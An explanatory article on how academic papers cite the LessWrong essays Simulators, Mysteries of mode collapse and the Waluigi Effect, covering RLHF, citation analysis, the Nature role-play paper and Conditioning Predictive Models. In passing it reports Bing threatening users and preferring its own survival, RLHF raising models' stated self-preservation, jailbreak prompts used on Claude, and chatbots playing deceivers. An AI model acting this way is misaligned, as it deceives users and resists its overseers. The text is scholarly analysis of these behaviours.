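# How language model papers cite the "Simulators", "Mysteries of mode collapse" and "Waluigi Effect" essays

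## The three essays, and four ways a paper can use them

Language models are programs that continue a text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT run on them. Between September 2022 and March 2023, two writers posted three essays about how these models behave on LessWrong, an internet forum. *Simulators* described a model as a rule that can generate many characters. *Mysteries of mode collapse* described models that, after further training, kept giving nearly the same answer to questions with many acceptable answers. *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* claimed that training a model to have a good trait makes the opposite trait easier to bring out.

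Researchers cite these essays in papers on role-play, personas, jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its safety training) and the diversity of model output. No journal or conference reviewed any of the three. How much that matters depends on how a paper uses the essay. An error in an essay could undermine the conclusion of a paper that relies on the essay's claim, but it wouldn't affect a paper that only borrows a word.

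### How a language model writes

A model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Developers train it by next-token prediction on a very large body of text, adjusting the model at each position to make the token that actually followed more likely. The usual penalty is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. The average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the text. If "cat" follows a certain phrase half the time, the best probability for "cat" is one half, and a model that always gives it a probability of 1 is penalized heavily whenever another token follows.

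The program writes by drawing one token at random according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating. This is called sampling, and it means the same prompt (the text a user supplies) can lead to different answers. In a simplified example, only four words can follow the phrase "In the garden sat a".

| Next word | Model's own probabilities (T = 1) | T = 0.5 | T = 2 | After a training that narrows the output (T = 1) |
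|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| dog | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.01 |
| fox | 0.125 | 0.045 | 0.185 | 0.01 |
| hen | 0.125 | 0.045 | 0.185 | 0.01 |
| Entropy in bits | 1.75 | 1.19 | 1.94 | 0.24 |

Temperature, written T, is a setting the user can change when sampling. The program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they add up to one. A low temperature favours the most likely word, and close to zero the program writes "cat" every time. A high temperature makes the probabilities more equal. Entropy, H = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is 2 bits when four words are equally likely and 0 when one word is certain.

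The last column resembles the effect of a very low temperature, except that "dog" and "fox" are now equally likely. The original model gave "dog" twice the probability of "fox", and no temperature setting can restore that difference. At T = 2, "cat" falls to 0.77 and the other three words rise to 0.08 each. Further training can therefore remove information that a user cannot recover by changing the temperature.

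### From base model to assistant

A model with only this predictive training is a base model. It has not been trained to be correct or polite. In an example from *The Waluigi Effect*, a base model asked which colour angers a bull will tend to answer "red", because it has learned to continue internet text, which repeats that misconception.

Developers usually train a model further before releasing it to the public. In supervised fine-tuning, they write or collect examples of good answers and continue training the model on them with the same next-token prediction objective.

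Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the objective. People score or compare the model's answers, a second model learns to predict their ratings, and the developers adjust the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Matching the frequencies in a text is no longer a goal in itself. Suppose the rating model gives "cat" a score of 1.0 and each of the other words 0.9. The base model's spread then scores 0.95 on average, while a model that always writes "cat" scores 1.0. Pure reward maximisation therefore pushes the entropy towards zero here, even though few readers would care about the difference in score. Developers commonly counteract this by adding a penalty for straying from the starting model.

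Outsiders cannot always tell which method a company used to train a model. The first version of *Mysteries of mode collapse* attributed a model's behaviour to RLHF, but its author later learned that the model had probably never been trained that way.

### Two forums without journal review

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded LessWrong in 2009 as a forum on reasoning, decision-making and artificial intelligence. Anyone can read it, and anyone who registers can post. The Alignment Forum is a smaller sister site for technical research on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend. It opened under its present name on 29 October 2018, according to an Effective Altruism Forum wiki entry edited by Pablo (2022). Everything posted on the Alignment Forum also appears on LessWrong.

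About 50 to 100 members can post and comment directly on the Alignment Forum, according to its *How do I get started in AI Alignment research?*. The administrators accept very few new members and send most applicants to LessWrong, according to a reply in the thread *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership*. When a non-member submits a post, the Forum's notice *AF Non Member Submission Success* promises a decision within three days, and the public can read and discuss the post on LessWrong in the meantime. The decision filters what the Forum displays, whereas a journal's referees can ask for another experiment before a paper appears. The organisers of a planned peer-reviewed journal want that kind of scrutiny, and call peer review "a crucial public good" in *An Alignment Journal*.

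Forum posts do receive informal criticism. Janus, who wrote *Simulators* under that pen name, thanks eight people for feedback on drafts. In a comment below the essay, a reader disputed Janus's claim that Decision Transformer, a system that learns to act by predicting recorded actions, could reach the best results in its field after training on random behaviour. The reader had run that experiment, and training on random data gave 4% of the performance that expert data gave. Such a comment can be as sharp as a referee's report, but nobody has to act on it, and someone who knows the essay only from a paper's reference list won't see it.

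Authors can also edit a post at any time. The title of *Mysteries of mode collapse* used to end with "due to RLHF", so a reference list may use either title.

### The essays

*Simulators* appeared in September 2022, just before the release of ChatGPT according to *Janus' Simulators*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten. Janus calls the model a simulator and each character or process it generates a simulacrum (plural simulacra). Janus compares the simulator to a law of physics and simulacra to objects that obey it. Simulacra can have goals that the simulator does not share. Janus supports this view with conceptual argument and illustrations. In a later comment, Janus wrote that the essay "mostly says obvious and uncontroversial things" and gives people words for them. Another reader in the same thread thought its core thesis was wrong.

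Janus also wrote *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), while working at Conjecture, an AI safety company. Conjecture's copy is dated 8 November. The term "mode collapse" comes from research on generative adversarial networks, an older kind of generative model, and in the essay it means a drastic bias towards particular completions. The essay's evidence is observed output, as Janus gave prompts to davinci, an OpenAI base model, and to text-davinci-002, a model with further training, and showed the probabilities side by side. Two planned sections, on hypotheses and on proposed experiments, stayed in a draft.

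Cleo Nardo posted *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)* in March 2023. Nardo calls the character that developers want Luigi and its opposite Waluigi, after Luigi's scheming counterpart in Nintendo's video games. The essay, which builds on *Simulators*, treats a chatbot as a superposition, a weighted mixture of all the simulacra that fit the text so far. It argues that the unwanted simulacra stay in the mixture and tend to take over eventually. Nardo calls this last claim a "tentative conjecture" and supports it with theoretical arguments about simulacra and with conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot, also known as Sydney, became rude and stayed that way. Nardo separately claims that RLHF will not remove the unwanted characters, partly on the basis of experiments by Perez and colleagues.

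These differences in support limit what a later paper can fairly cite each essay for. A paper can cite the mode collapse essay as evidence of how a few models behaved in 2022. *Simulators* reports no measurements, so a paper that cites it for a fact about models is relying on an argument.

### Four kinds of citation and the deletion test

To tell the uses apart, we can remove the citation and anything the paper accepts from the essay without checking, then see what the paper has lost. The table does this for four versions of a sentence about fine-tuning in an imaginary paper on machine-written stories.

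| Kind | Invented sentence | What deletion costs |
|---|---|---|
| Framing citation | "Fine-tuning narrowed what our model wrote, which Janus would call mode collapse." | A name. The paper's own counts still show the narrowing. |
| Premise citation | "Because fine-tuning narrows what a model writes, as Janus argues, we took all our stories from a base model." | The reason for a choice on which the rest of the study depends. |
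| Evidence citation | "Fine-tuning narrows what a model writes, as Janus observed." | The support for a statement of fact, which becomes a bare assertion. |
| Test citation | "Janus holds that fine-tuning narrows what a model writes; we count distinct stories before and after it." | The claim under examination. The count remains, without the question that it answers. |

A citation used as a premise can look identical to one used as evidence, so telling them apart requires reading past the citing sentence. The cited claim is a premise if the paper goes on to derive something from it or designs its study around it, and evidence if the paper reports it as a finding without building on it.

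Terminology needs similar care. "Mode collapse" can be a plain label for repetitive output, but "simulacrum" implies that the character is separate from the model. A paper may introduce the word as vocabulary and then argue that a chatbot's stated wish to survive belongs only to the character. That argument depends on the separation being real, so the citation serves as a premise even if the paper presents it as a source of terminology.

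Citations of the same kind can differ in how much they matter to a paper. Deleting an essay cited as evidence alongside five experimental studies would weaken the claim only a little, but deleting it would weaken the claim a good deal if it were the only source. A paper may also cite the same essay twice for different purposes, in which case each mention should be judged separately.

The correction to *Mysteries of mode collapse*, that its main model had probably not had RLHF, shows why the four uses are worth distinguishing. If the invented sentences said "RLHF" instead of "fine-tuning", the correction would undermine two of them, but not the framing version, whose authors had counted their own stories, or the test version, whose authors were checking the claim anyway.

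### Earlier research on citation function

The closest precedent for the deletion test is a distinction Moravcsik and Murugesan drew in 1975 between organic citations, which a reader needs in order to understand the citing article, and perfunctory ones, which only acknowledge earlier work. They found that 40% of citations were perfunctory. *Automatic classification of citation function* (Teufel, Siddharthan and Tidhar, 2006) cites this result as a reason to distrust raw citation counts.

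Teufel and colleagues drew up 12 categories for citations in computational linguistics articles, among them weakness of the cited work, use of its tools or data, and use of it as a starting point. Their central rule is that an annotator must be able to point to words that signal the citation's purpose, such as "better" or "used by us", and may not draw on knowledge of the field or of the authors. The three of them independently labelled 548 citations in 26 articles and reached a kappa of 0.72. Kappa is (A − E)/(1 − E), where A is the observed rate of agreement and E is the rate expected by chance, so 0 means chance agreement and 1 means full agreement. They considered 0.72 quite high for so many categories.

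Neutral citations made up 62.7% of the total. Citations of work that supports the citing paper's argument, or is supported by it, made up 1.1%. An older count by Spiegel-Rüsing, which Teufel and colleagues mention in a footnote, seems to contradict this. She found that 80% of the 2,309 citations she examined substantiated statements. The rule about signals probably explains the difference. A reference after a plain statement of fact substantiates that statement, but the statement contains no phrase signalling support, so an annotator has to mark the citation neutral.

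Twelve years later, *Measuring the Evolution of a Scientific Field through Citation Frames* (Jurgens, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) merged several earlier schemes into six classes: background, motivation, use, extension, comparison or contrast, and future work. None of the six is reserved for evidence. Background citations make up 1,021 of the 1,969 in the labelled set (52%), even though the team sought extra examples of rarer classes. The paper's example of a background citation attaches a reference to a technical term ("This is often referred to as ..."), as a framing citation does. An evidence citation would usually go into the same class.

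This is the most important distinction for the three essays, and both schemes blur it. They were built for a different purpose, labelling citations by machine, and Jurgens and colleagues went on to label the papers of an entire field. The deletion test is slower because it requires reading the whole argument. The Cambridge group's own corpus gives some support for reading beyond the citing sentence. Of 600 sentences that stated a contrast with other work, 69% did not contain the citation in question, which appeared in an earlier sentence, so anyone who read only the sentence with the citation would have missed the criticism.

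The deletion test is less reliable than the labels used by Teufel and colleagues, who could test their agreement because they tied every label to visible words. The deletion test requires a judgement about what an argument needs, and it has no kappa score. Two careful readers might well disagree over whether a paper's argument needs its premise or would reach the same conclusion without it.

### Which papers the cases include

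The cases below include papers that show the citation in context and some papers on the same subjects that don't cite the essays. A paper counts as citing an essay only if the citation appears in its text or reference list. Using the word "simulacra" or "Waluigi" is not enough, because people can pick up these words elsewhere.

This selection favours papers that discuss an essay at some length, so it can show how each use works but not how often it occurs. The citation studies found that most citations in computational linguistics are passing mentions. If the same is true of citations of the three essays, this selection includes too few passing mentions.

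## The role-play paper: the simulator picture as vocabulary

The role-play paper, published in *Nature* in November 2023, describes chatbots with words taken from *Simulators*. It offers those words as a better vocabulary for talking about what chatbots do. How much of the essay's argument the paper adopts along with this vocabulary depends on what Janus argued and which parts held up when forum readers attacked it.

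### Why Janus rejected the older categories

*Simulators* is an essay about base models. Janus uses "GPT" in it to mean any transformer (the neural network design behind most language models) trained to predict the next token. Writers on AI safety had long sorted imagined AI systems into agents, oracles and tools, and Janus argues that GPT fits none of them well.

An agent acts to achieve a goal. GPT can write a character who pursues a goal, and in one of the essay's examples it continues a prompt about a smuggler by working out the bribes and the visas. But the goal comes from the prompt, and a different prompt would produce a character with the opposite goal. Janus also argues against the idea that GPT has a single underlying goal of predicting text well. An agent with that goal should try to make text more predictable, improve itself and stop people from shutting it down. Training gives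 GPT no reason to do any of this, because developers compare its prediction with the token that actually came next and never score it on the consequences of acting.

An oracle tries to give true answers, but GPT gives likely continuations, which are often false because people write fiction and repeat mistakes. Even when the model could answer correctly, whether it does depends on the prompt. One user whom Janus quotes got a correct answer by telling the model to simulate a "supersmart" version of itself.

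A tool performs one specific task. People use GPT for drafting and coding, but nobody trained it specifically for those tasks. Janus also considers "behaviour cloning", which means learning a skill by copying someone who has it. This term fits better, but it suggests a single demonstrator, whereas GPT learns from many writers and can continue prompts that none of them wrote.

### The simulation objective and the comparison with physics

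Janus's own category starts from the training penalty, −log *p*. Let *q* be the true probability of each possible next token and *p* the model's probability. The average penalty is −Σ *q* log *p*, which we can split into two parts:

−Σ *q* log *p* = −Σ *q* log *q* + Σ *q* log(*q*/*p*)

The first part is the entropy of the text, which no model can reduce. The second part measures the mismatch between model and text, and it is zero only when *p* equals *q*. Training therefore pushes the model towards realism, whether or not the text is true or clever. Janus calls this the simulation objective.

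The model then runs repeatedly, sampling one token at a time, and Janus compares this loop to physics. The laws of physics take the world from its present state to the next, and GPT does the same with a text.

We don't confuse the laws of physics with the things that obey them. If a student fails an exam, we attribute the failure to the student, even though the laws of physics governed every movement of the student's pen. Another student may pass under the same laws. Janus thinks people do make this mistake when they say that GPT got a question wrong, because the wrong answer came from a particular character produced by a particular prompt. The essay's other example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule. Patterns called gliders travel across the grid while the rule stays the same. GPT is the simulator, corresponding to the rule, and the characters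 in its text are the simulacra, corresponding to the gliders.

This distinction makes some confusing questions easier to handle. For example, the answer to "Is GPT an agent?" is different for the simulator than for a simulacrum that is planning a bank robbery. Janus separately argues that a predictor can simulate agents with any goals, and some alignment papers later used this claim as a starting point.

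Janus warns that the point about knowledge doesn't carry over neatly from physics to GPT. One reason is that a student's knowledge of chemistry is in the student's brain, while GPT's is in the trained network, so some of GPT's knowledge belongs to the "law" and is available to many characters at once.

The support for all this is argument, analogy and long experience of using GPT-3. The closest thing to measurement is a footnote listing other people's results, including one in which reordering the examples in a prompt raised benchmark accuracy by up to 30%. Such results show that performance depends heavily on the prompt. They don't favour the simulator picture over its rivals, since someone who thought of GPT as a tool sensitive to wording would expect them too.

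### The forum dispute

The most detailed criticism came in a review below the essay. The reviewer takes a simulator to be something that predicts a system by stepping it forward in time, and doubts that GPT predicts text this way. The review's best example is a web page that shows a hash, which is a short scrambled code computed from an input, followed by the input itself. Computing the hash is easy, but recovering the input from it is practically impossible. The writer of the page had the input all along, but a model has to predict it from the hash, and simulating the writer step by step won't solve that problem. The reviewer concludes that much of what a model must do to predict text is ordinary problem-solving.

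Defenders replied that Janus had never made a claim about the inside of the network. On their reading, the text is the world that changes over time, each added token is one time step, and how GPT computes the probabilities for that token is a separate matter. One reader suggested distinguishing behavioural simulators, which imitate the output of a process, from procedural simulators, which imitate the process itself. On this view, base models are clearly behavioural simulators and probably not procedural ones.

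The reviewer then asked what the weaker claim predicts. AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself, also moves from one state to the next, so it might count as a simulator too. A defender answered that nobody can give AlphaZero the first 20 moves of a Magnus Carlsen game and have it continue in his style, because its training rewarded strong moves, not imitation. Another defender's rule for forecasting a base model's output was to work out which real-world process most likely produced the text so far and predict what that process would write next. This defender conceded that the rule fails on hard calculations and limited it to base models. The reviewer agreed that the rule gives reasonable forecasts but objected that it only restates the task the model learned.

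The defenders seem right about most of the essay. But if it makes no claim about the inside of the network, as they read it, readers can't use it to work out what is going on there, as some had tried to do. The reviewer had seen people conclude that base models cannot be aware of their own situation, that language models cannot outperform humans, and that developers can safely scale them up without limit. These readers had some basis in the text, since Janus writes that training pushes models to "reverse-engineer the (semantic) physics of the training distribution", which sounds like a claim about what the network learns.

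Despite the dispute, the simulator vocabulary is still useful because it encourages a good habit. Before saying that a model knows, believes or wants something, we should ask which prompt produced the text and whether another prompt would have produced a different character.

### Where the role-play paper cites forum posts

*Role-Play with Large Language Models*, a preprint that Murray Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds posted in May 2023, begins by noting that it is natural to say a chatbot "knows" or "thinks", and that avoiding such words makes prose clumsy. Taken literally, though, these words exaggerate how much a chatbot resembles a person. Shanahan was then at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and at Imperial College London, and his co-authors were at the research group Eleuther AI.

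Their solution follows from how developers turn a base model into a chatbot, or "dialogue agent". The developers write a hidden opening that describes the agent's character and gives some sample dialogue, as in the script of a play. The user's message follows, and the model continues the script. The most likely continuation is something the described character would say, so the agent plays that character. As the conversation grows, it adds to the description or overrides it, so a user can draw the agent into a quite different role. Shanahan and colleagues use this to explain why Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened some users and declared its love to others in February 2023.

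Role-play is the simpler of two pictures in the paper. The paper argues that its weakness is that it suggests an actor who has studied one part in advance, when a chatbot is more like a performer in improvised theatre. It then introduces the second picture, a superposition of simulacra, and cites "Simulators". The preprint cites forum posts in three places.

| Place in the preprint | Forum post | Statement it accompanies | Kind of citation |
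|---|---|---|---|
| Introduction | *Simulators* | A dialogue agent is a superposition of simulacra within a multiverse of possible characters | Framing |
| Section on role-play | A post by Cleo Nardo on predicting GPT-4's output | The characters in the training text largely determine which roles an agent takes on | Premise |
| Section on simulation | *Simulators* | A model can generate "an infinity of simulacra" | Framing |

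Nardo's post is *Want to predict/explain/control the output of GPT-4?*, which advises studying the world instead of the design of the network. It is easily confused with *The Waluigi Effect*, which Nardo published in the same month. The preprint cites neither *The Waluigi Effect* nor *Mysteries of mode collapse*, though the latter would have been a relevant source for one sentence. Shanahan and colleagues write, without citing a source, that the guardrails added by fine-tuning "can also attenuate a model's creativity".

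The citation to Nardo matters most of the three because Shanahan and colleagues reason from the statement it accompanies. They argue that science fiction is full of AI systems that attack humans to protect themselves, so a chatbot with the right prompt will play such a system. The citation is therefore a premise citation, but the paper could easily replace it, since hardly anyone would deny that internet text contains novels and film scripts.

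The paper's two citations of Janus supply vocabulary. It cites an earlier paper by Reynolds and McDonell, not the essay, even for the image of a branching tree of possible continuations, which it calls a multiverse. Without the citations of Janus, the paper would lack a source for "simulacra" and give less credit for the idea, but it would keep its argument, which Shanahan and colleagues make with their own example.

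### The game of 20 questions

In the game of 20 questions, one player thinks of an object and the other tries to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. Shanahan and colleagues argue that a chatbot in the first role never chooses an object and sticks to it, as a human would. It produces each answer on the spot, constrained only to be consistent with the earlier ones.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, the superposition before the first question is a set of four candidates for the secret object: an apple with probability 0.4, a cat with 0.3, a dog with 0.2 and a chair with 0.1. The user asks whether the object is an animal. The chatbot will answer "yes" with probability 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5. If it does, the superposition shrinks to the cat and the dog, with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 after rescaling.

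After giving up and asking for the object, the user can test whether the chatbot chose one at the start. Many chat programs let the user discard the last reply and generate another from the same text. In the example, two such replies name different objects with probability 1 − (0.6² + 0.4²) = 0.48. If the chatbot had chosen the cat at the start, both replies would be "cat". According to Shanahan and colleagues, a chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the earlier answers equally well.

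This argument doesn't depend on *Simulators*. Anyone who can regenerate a chatbot's replies can check it. It also improves on the essay in one respect, by describing an observation that would count against the simulator picture. If regenerated replies always named the same object, the claim that nothing is settled in advance would lose its support.

The paper doesn't report how many games were played or how often the object changed. A different object on the second try shows that the first reply didn't simply report a fixed choice, but it doesn't show whether the network was representing several candidates or none. Getting the same object every time would also be hard to interpret, because a chatbot at a temperature near zero does that even if it hadn't chosen an object beforehand. Shanahan and colleagues also point out in a footnote that a chatbot that writes private notes could record an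 object at the start and keep to it.

The larger gap is in the step from objects to characters. Shanahan and colleagues compare the secret object to the character a chatbot plays, and say the chatbot never commits to a single one of either. But their example is ChatGPT, which its developers had fine-tuned to be a helpful assistant. When ChatGPT names a cat on one try and a dog on the next, the object changes but the polite assistant naming it stays the same. The game is good evidence that a chatbot needn't commit to an object. To show the same for characters, one would have to regenerate replies and see whether the personality changes.

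### A vocabulary with claims attached

Shanahan and colleagues want words that are useful for describing and shaping a chatbot's behaviour, stay true to how the system works, and don't make it sound human. They don't mean to imply that a chatbot contains explicit representations of simulacra, and they add, "There is no need to take a stance on this here."

Because of this caution, most of the forum criticism doesn't apply to the paper. The reviewer's hash example counts against the idea that GPT internally simulates a writer step by step through time, but Shanahan and colleagues don't claim that it does.

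The role-play paper does, however, take a firm position on what chatbots are. It says that the simulator has no agency of its own and no beliefs, preferences or goals, that a base model has no authentic voice, and that with a dialogue agent it is "role-play all the way down". It also says there was "no-one at home" when the Bing chatbot reportedly told a user that it would probably choose its own survival over his. A choice of vocabulary can't establish these claims.

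They argue that the training text is full of human characters who fear death, so a model that continues human-like dialogue will produce characters who fear it too. This shows that a chatbot could talk about survival without wanting anything, but it doesn't rule out that something in the network works towards a goal. Janus's argument that training never rewards consequences would help to rule that out, at least for base models, but the paper neither repeats it nor cites *Simulators* at this point. The early mentions of *Simulators* only supply vocabulary for framing the discussion, but here the distinction between simulator and simulacra has become an unstated premise.

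The vocabulary does lead to testable claims about false statements. Shanahan and colleagues distinguish three cases and describe how each would look from the outside.

- **Making things up.** The agent gives very different answers when the user regenerates the reply.
- **Speaking "in good faith".** A model whose training ended before the 2022 World Cup will say that France are the champions, and will say so nearly every time.
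- **Playing a deceiver.** The answers may be steady within one conversation but differ between conversations. A chatbot playing a dishonest car dealer would mislead one buyer about a car's age and another about its mileage, depending on what each already knew. A person who posed as both buyers could expose it.

A reader can use these tests without accepting anything in *Simulators*. They work best on base models because they rely on how much the answers vary. If fine-tuning has narrowed a model's output, as in the last column of the "cat" and "dog" table above, the model may repeat the same made-up answer every time and appear to have made an honest mistake.

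### From preprint to Nature

DeepMind's listing of the journal article, *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023), dates it 8 November 2023. The abstract changed only slightly between versions. Where the preprint has "it is imperative that we develop" better ways of describing chatbots, the accepted manuscript held by Imperial College London, *Role-play with large language models* (2023), has "we must develop". The final abstract, reproduced in the blog post *Role play with large language models* (2025), also replaces "In this paper" with "Here" and drops the hyphen from "role-play".

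None of these abstracts contains the words "simulator", "simulacra" or "superposition". They present role-play as the paper's idea, so someone who reads only the abstract won't learn that there is a second picture or where it came from. The three forum citations in the table above are from the preprint, and the published version's may differ because journals sometimes ask for changes to references. Shanahan acknowledges the debt on his website, where he discusses the Nature paper on a page titled *Large Language Models* and says that the role-play angle "draws heavily" on *Simulators*.

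That acknowledgement is compatible with the label "framing", because a paper can take most of its central idea from an essay without relying on the essay as evidence. This paper owes much of its idea to the essay but relies on it fairly little as evidence. Janus was glad that Nature had accepted the paper but also surprised, because they didn't think that it or *Simulators* made the kind of claims that academics usually consider substantial.

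Publication also changed what later papers cite. Shanahan's *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) uses the essay's word "simulacra" in its title and cites the Nature article for role-play. *The Xeno Sutra* (2025), which asks whether an AI-generated "sacred" text can have meaning, lists the same article. A reader who follows these references reaches a peer-reviewed journal first and would have to follow another reference to reach the forum.

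### Does the picture fit newer models?

Shanahan and colleagues limit their paper to base models, although most of their examples come from Bing and ChatGPT. They say that it is unclear how fine-tuning affects the simulator picture and that "the distinction between simulator and simulacra may start to break down." This is a serious limitation, because nearly everyone who talks to a language model talks to a fine-tuned one.

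*Three frameworks for AI mentality* explains that fine-tuning makes a model's character steadier. Base models are unpredictable and move between voices and personalities, whereas developers have trained consumer chatbots to keep to a particular role, typically a helpful, harmless and honest one. In terms of the superposition, nearly all the probability now lies on one character. It is still correct to say that the model maintains a distribution over characters, but this adds little to saying that it plays an assistant, at least until a user jailbreaks it.

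Shanahan's later work mostly keeps the simpler picture. A footnote in his *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024) sums up the Nature paper as suggesting that people can use human terms for chatbots "with a degree of impunity" if they frame the behaviour as role-play. His *Large Language Models* page applies this to chatbots in general. If a chatbot responds with fear or threats when a user tells it that it will be shut down, the simplest explanation is that it is playing an AI under threat, a character familiar from science fiction.

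For a fine-tuned model this explanation is probably incomplete. Perez and colleagues, whom the preprint cites, found that some forms of RLHF made models more likely to express a desire for self-preservation. Science fiction in the training text can't explain that increase by itself, because the same stories were there before RLHF. The later training must have made the character more likely to appear, or given the model a tendency of its own. Shanahan and colleagues reply that fine-tuning makes it no more justified to take the stated desire literally, so the role-play framing remains useful. That is reasonable advice on how to talk about the behaviour, but it doesn't explain what caused the increase.

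### Janus as an object of study

A year after the Nature article, *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024) applied the role-play framing to a fine-tuned model, Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Beth Singler, of the University of Zurich, has done fieldwork among New Age and transhumanist groups. The paper examines two conversations that Shanahan had with Claude in March 2024. The first (43,000 words) was about consciousness, and the second (14,000 words) was about the end of the world and spiritual matters. Both began with jailbreaks, one of which used a prompt from LessWrong that told the model nobody would see its answer if it whispered.

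Shanahan and Singler treat the conversations as an ethnographer would treat interviews with believers, setting aside whether Claude's statements about itself are true. They examine where its imagery comes from and how the human shaped the exchange. Claude whispered when Shanahan whispered and stopped when he stopped. It accepted the imaginary cup of tea he offered and kept sipping it, but never introduced an imaginary object of its own. We would expect this under the role-play framing, because the role develops from the conversation so far.

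Shanahan and Singler are as cautious about the framing as the earlier paper was. They write that "one way to think" of such systems is as playing a character, and that their analysis doesn't require a firm stance. They describe a character whose role the model refines as it goes along, but don't use the idea of superposition. In a footnote, they mention a complication that the base-model paper could ignore. Companies sometimes fine-tune models on ideal answers written by experts, and Shanahan and Singler could not rule out that Anthropic had done this for questions about consciousness. If it had, some of Claude's philosophical remarks would come from that training rather than from a character found in the wider training text.

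Shanahan and Singler report that Janus had experimented extensively with drawing Claude into similar conversations and had posted the results on X. In April 2024 Holly Elmore, who heads a group campaigning for a pause in AI development, publicly asked what Janus was doing. Janus replied that Claude's abilities were "out of our ontological bounds", meaning roughly that they didn't fit existing categories. Other users called the project entertainment, a friendly approach to an alien creature, or a bid for attention. Shanahan described it as, among other things, studying "an exotic mind-like artefact", testing philosophical concepts to their limits, making performance art and having fun. Janus replied that Shanahan was "correct on all counts".

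The paper uses Janus's posts as evidence of what a community believes and does, which is different from any of the four kinds of citation. The posts can serve as this evidence whether or not the beliefs are correct. The reference list doesn't include *Simulators*. Shanahan says on his website that the role-play framing comes from that essay, but the paper cites only the Nature article for it.

The Waluigi essay, however, is in the list. It is cited in a discussion of hyperstition, the idea that a story can help bring about what it describes. Some people hope that spreading stories about kind AI systems will make future models kinder, because the stories will end up in the training text. Shanahan and Singler credit this mechanism to the role-play paper, which cited Nardo's other post for the statement that training text supplies the characters. They then ask why some members of the community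 spread sinister AI text instead. One possible motive they give is the belief that a model trained only on kind characters might turn into its opposite, for which they cite the Waluigi essay and a magazine article. They call the tendency "hypothesised" and attribute the belief to others, so this is a framing citation that provides a name and source for an idea they report without endorsing.

They are less guarded about the hopeful version, writing that their two conversations are "already evidence" that models trained on such stories tend to play benevolent AI roles. Two conversations with a single model, both steered by one author, are weak evidence for a tendency. Anthropic had also fine-tuned Claude to behave well, which would explain its benevolence even if the stories had no effect. A fairer test would compare base models trained on different collections of stories.

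## Alignment papers that reason from the simulator thesis

The role-play paper mostly borrowed terms from *Simulators*, but some AI alignment papers also build on one of its claims, which Janus calls the prediction orthogonality thesis. The thesis is that a model trained to predict can simulate agents that pursue any goal, at any skill level up to the model's own.

### One model, two chess players

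"Orthogonal" here means that two things can vary independently. An older thesis in AI safety holds that an agent can combine any level of intelligence with any goal. Janus adds the assumption that agents are predictable in principle, and concludes that a single predictor could imitate all of them. A footnote specifies that the model's objective must really be prediction, not some other goal it picked up during training.

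Suppose a base model has learned from records of chess games that include each player's rating. In one position, the player can either prevent checkmate with a quiet defensive move or capture a pawn. Grandmasters defend 95% of the time and beginners only 40%, and otherwise they take the pawn. If the model used the grandmasters' probabilities for a beginner's game, its average penalty would be −0.4 ln 0.95 − 0.6 ln 0.05 = 1.82. With the beginners' own probabilities, it would be 0.67. Training therefore pushes the model to play as well as the person whose game it is continuing, rather than to play well.

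The players a model simulates can also differ in their goals. A parent who is letting a child win at chess makes bad moves on purpose, and a model that has learned from enough such games can continue one of them. A model's own skill limits only how strong a player it can simulate. A model that can't see a checkmate coming can't reliably predict how a grandmaster will prevent it, but a strong model can still predict a beginner's mistakes.

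The thesis is only that a model *can* simulate these agents, not that anyone knows which prompt will produce the one they want.

### The model and its camera

In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) ask how people could safely get useful work out of a very capable language model. They see two reasons for hope. One is that the prediction orthogonality thesis "seems basically right", which they take to mean that people can steer a predictor towards different goals. The other is that prediction is a simple objective, so a model is more likely to really acquire it in training than to acquire a complicated one such as satisfying human preferences.

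These reasons depend on each other, because the thesis covers only models that actually aim to predict, and the argument from simplicity is the reason to expect such models. The first reason also goes beyond the essay, since a model that can simulate many agents may not let a user choose among them.

Their idea of a predictor comes from *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a 2021 report by Paul Christiano, Mark Xu and Ajeya Cotra. The report describes an AI system that predicts the footage from a security camera pointed at a diamond in a vault. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen in front of the camera, the footage can look the same as if the diamond were still there, so even an accurate prediction of the footage may not match what is in the vault.

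Hubinger and colleagues use "camera" as a metaphor for the whole process that turns events in the world into training text. People write about the events, websites publish the writing, and developers collect and filter it. To predict the text well, a model needs some representation of both the world and this process. The camera doesn't capture anything that never reaches the training text.

### Prompts as conditions

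On this view, a prompt is a condition, and the model gives its best guess at what would follow if the camera had recorded that text. To do this, the model has to infer things about the past as well as the future. Given a prompt in which somebody will dig up treasure in Toronto tomorrow, it should infer that the treasure was almost certainly there yesterday.

The model's inferences depend on the information it already has, so they can surprise the user. Suppose the prompt states that Hubinger has moved away from the San Francisco Bay Area. A model with little information about him might infer that he went home to his family, while a model with information that he grew up in the Bay Area might infer that there had been an earthquake.

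Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the method with text-davinci-003, a fine-tuned OpenAI model, at a temperature of zero. They gave it the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", and it continued with a statement that no single solution exists. They then put "ARC Technical Report" before the title, ARC being an alignment research group, and the model produced text presented as a full solution. The added words changed the kind of document the model produced but did not necessarily improve its content, since a document can be presented as a solution without solving the problem. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that using a fine-tuned model makes the result harder to interpret.

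They propose setting conditions under which the most likely author is a very good human researcher. The model would then write what that researcher would write, including research nobody has done yet. The thesis matters most here because the plan assumes the model can take on the goals and skills of the person it is predicting.

### When the likeliest author is another AI

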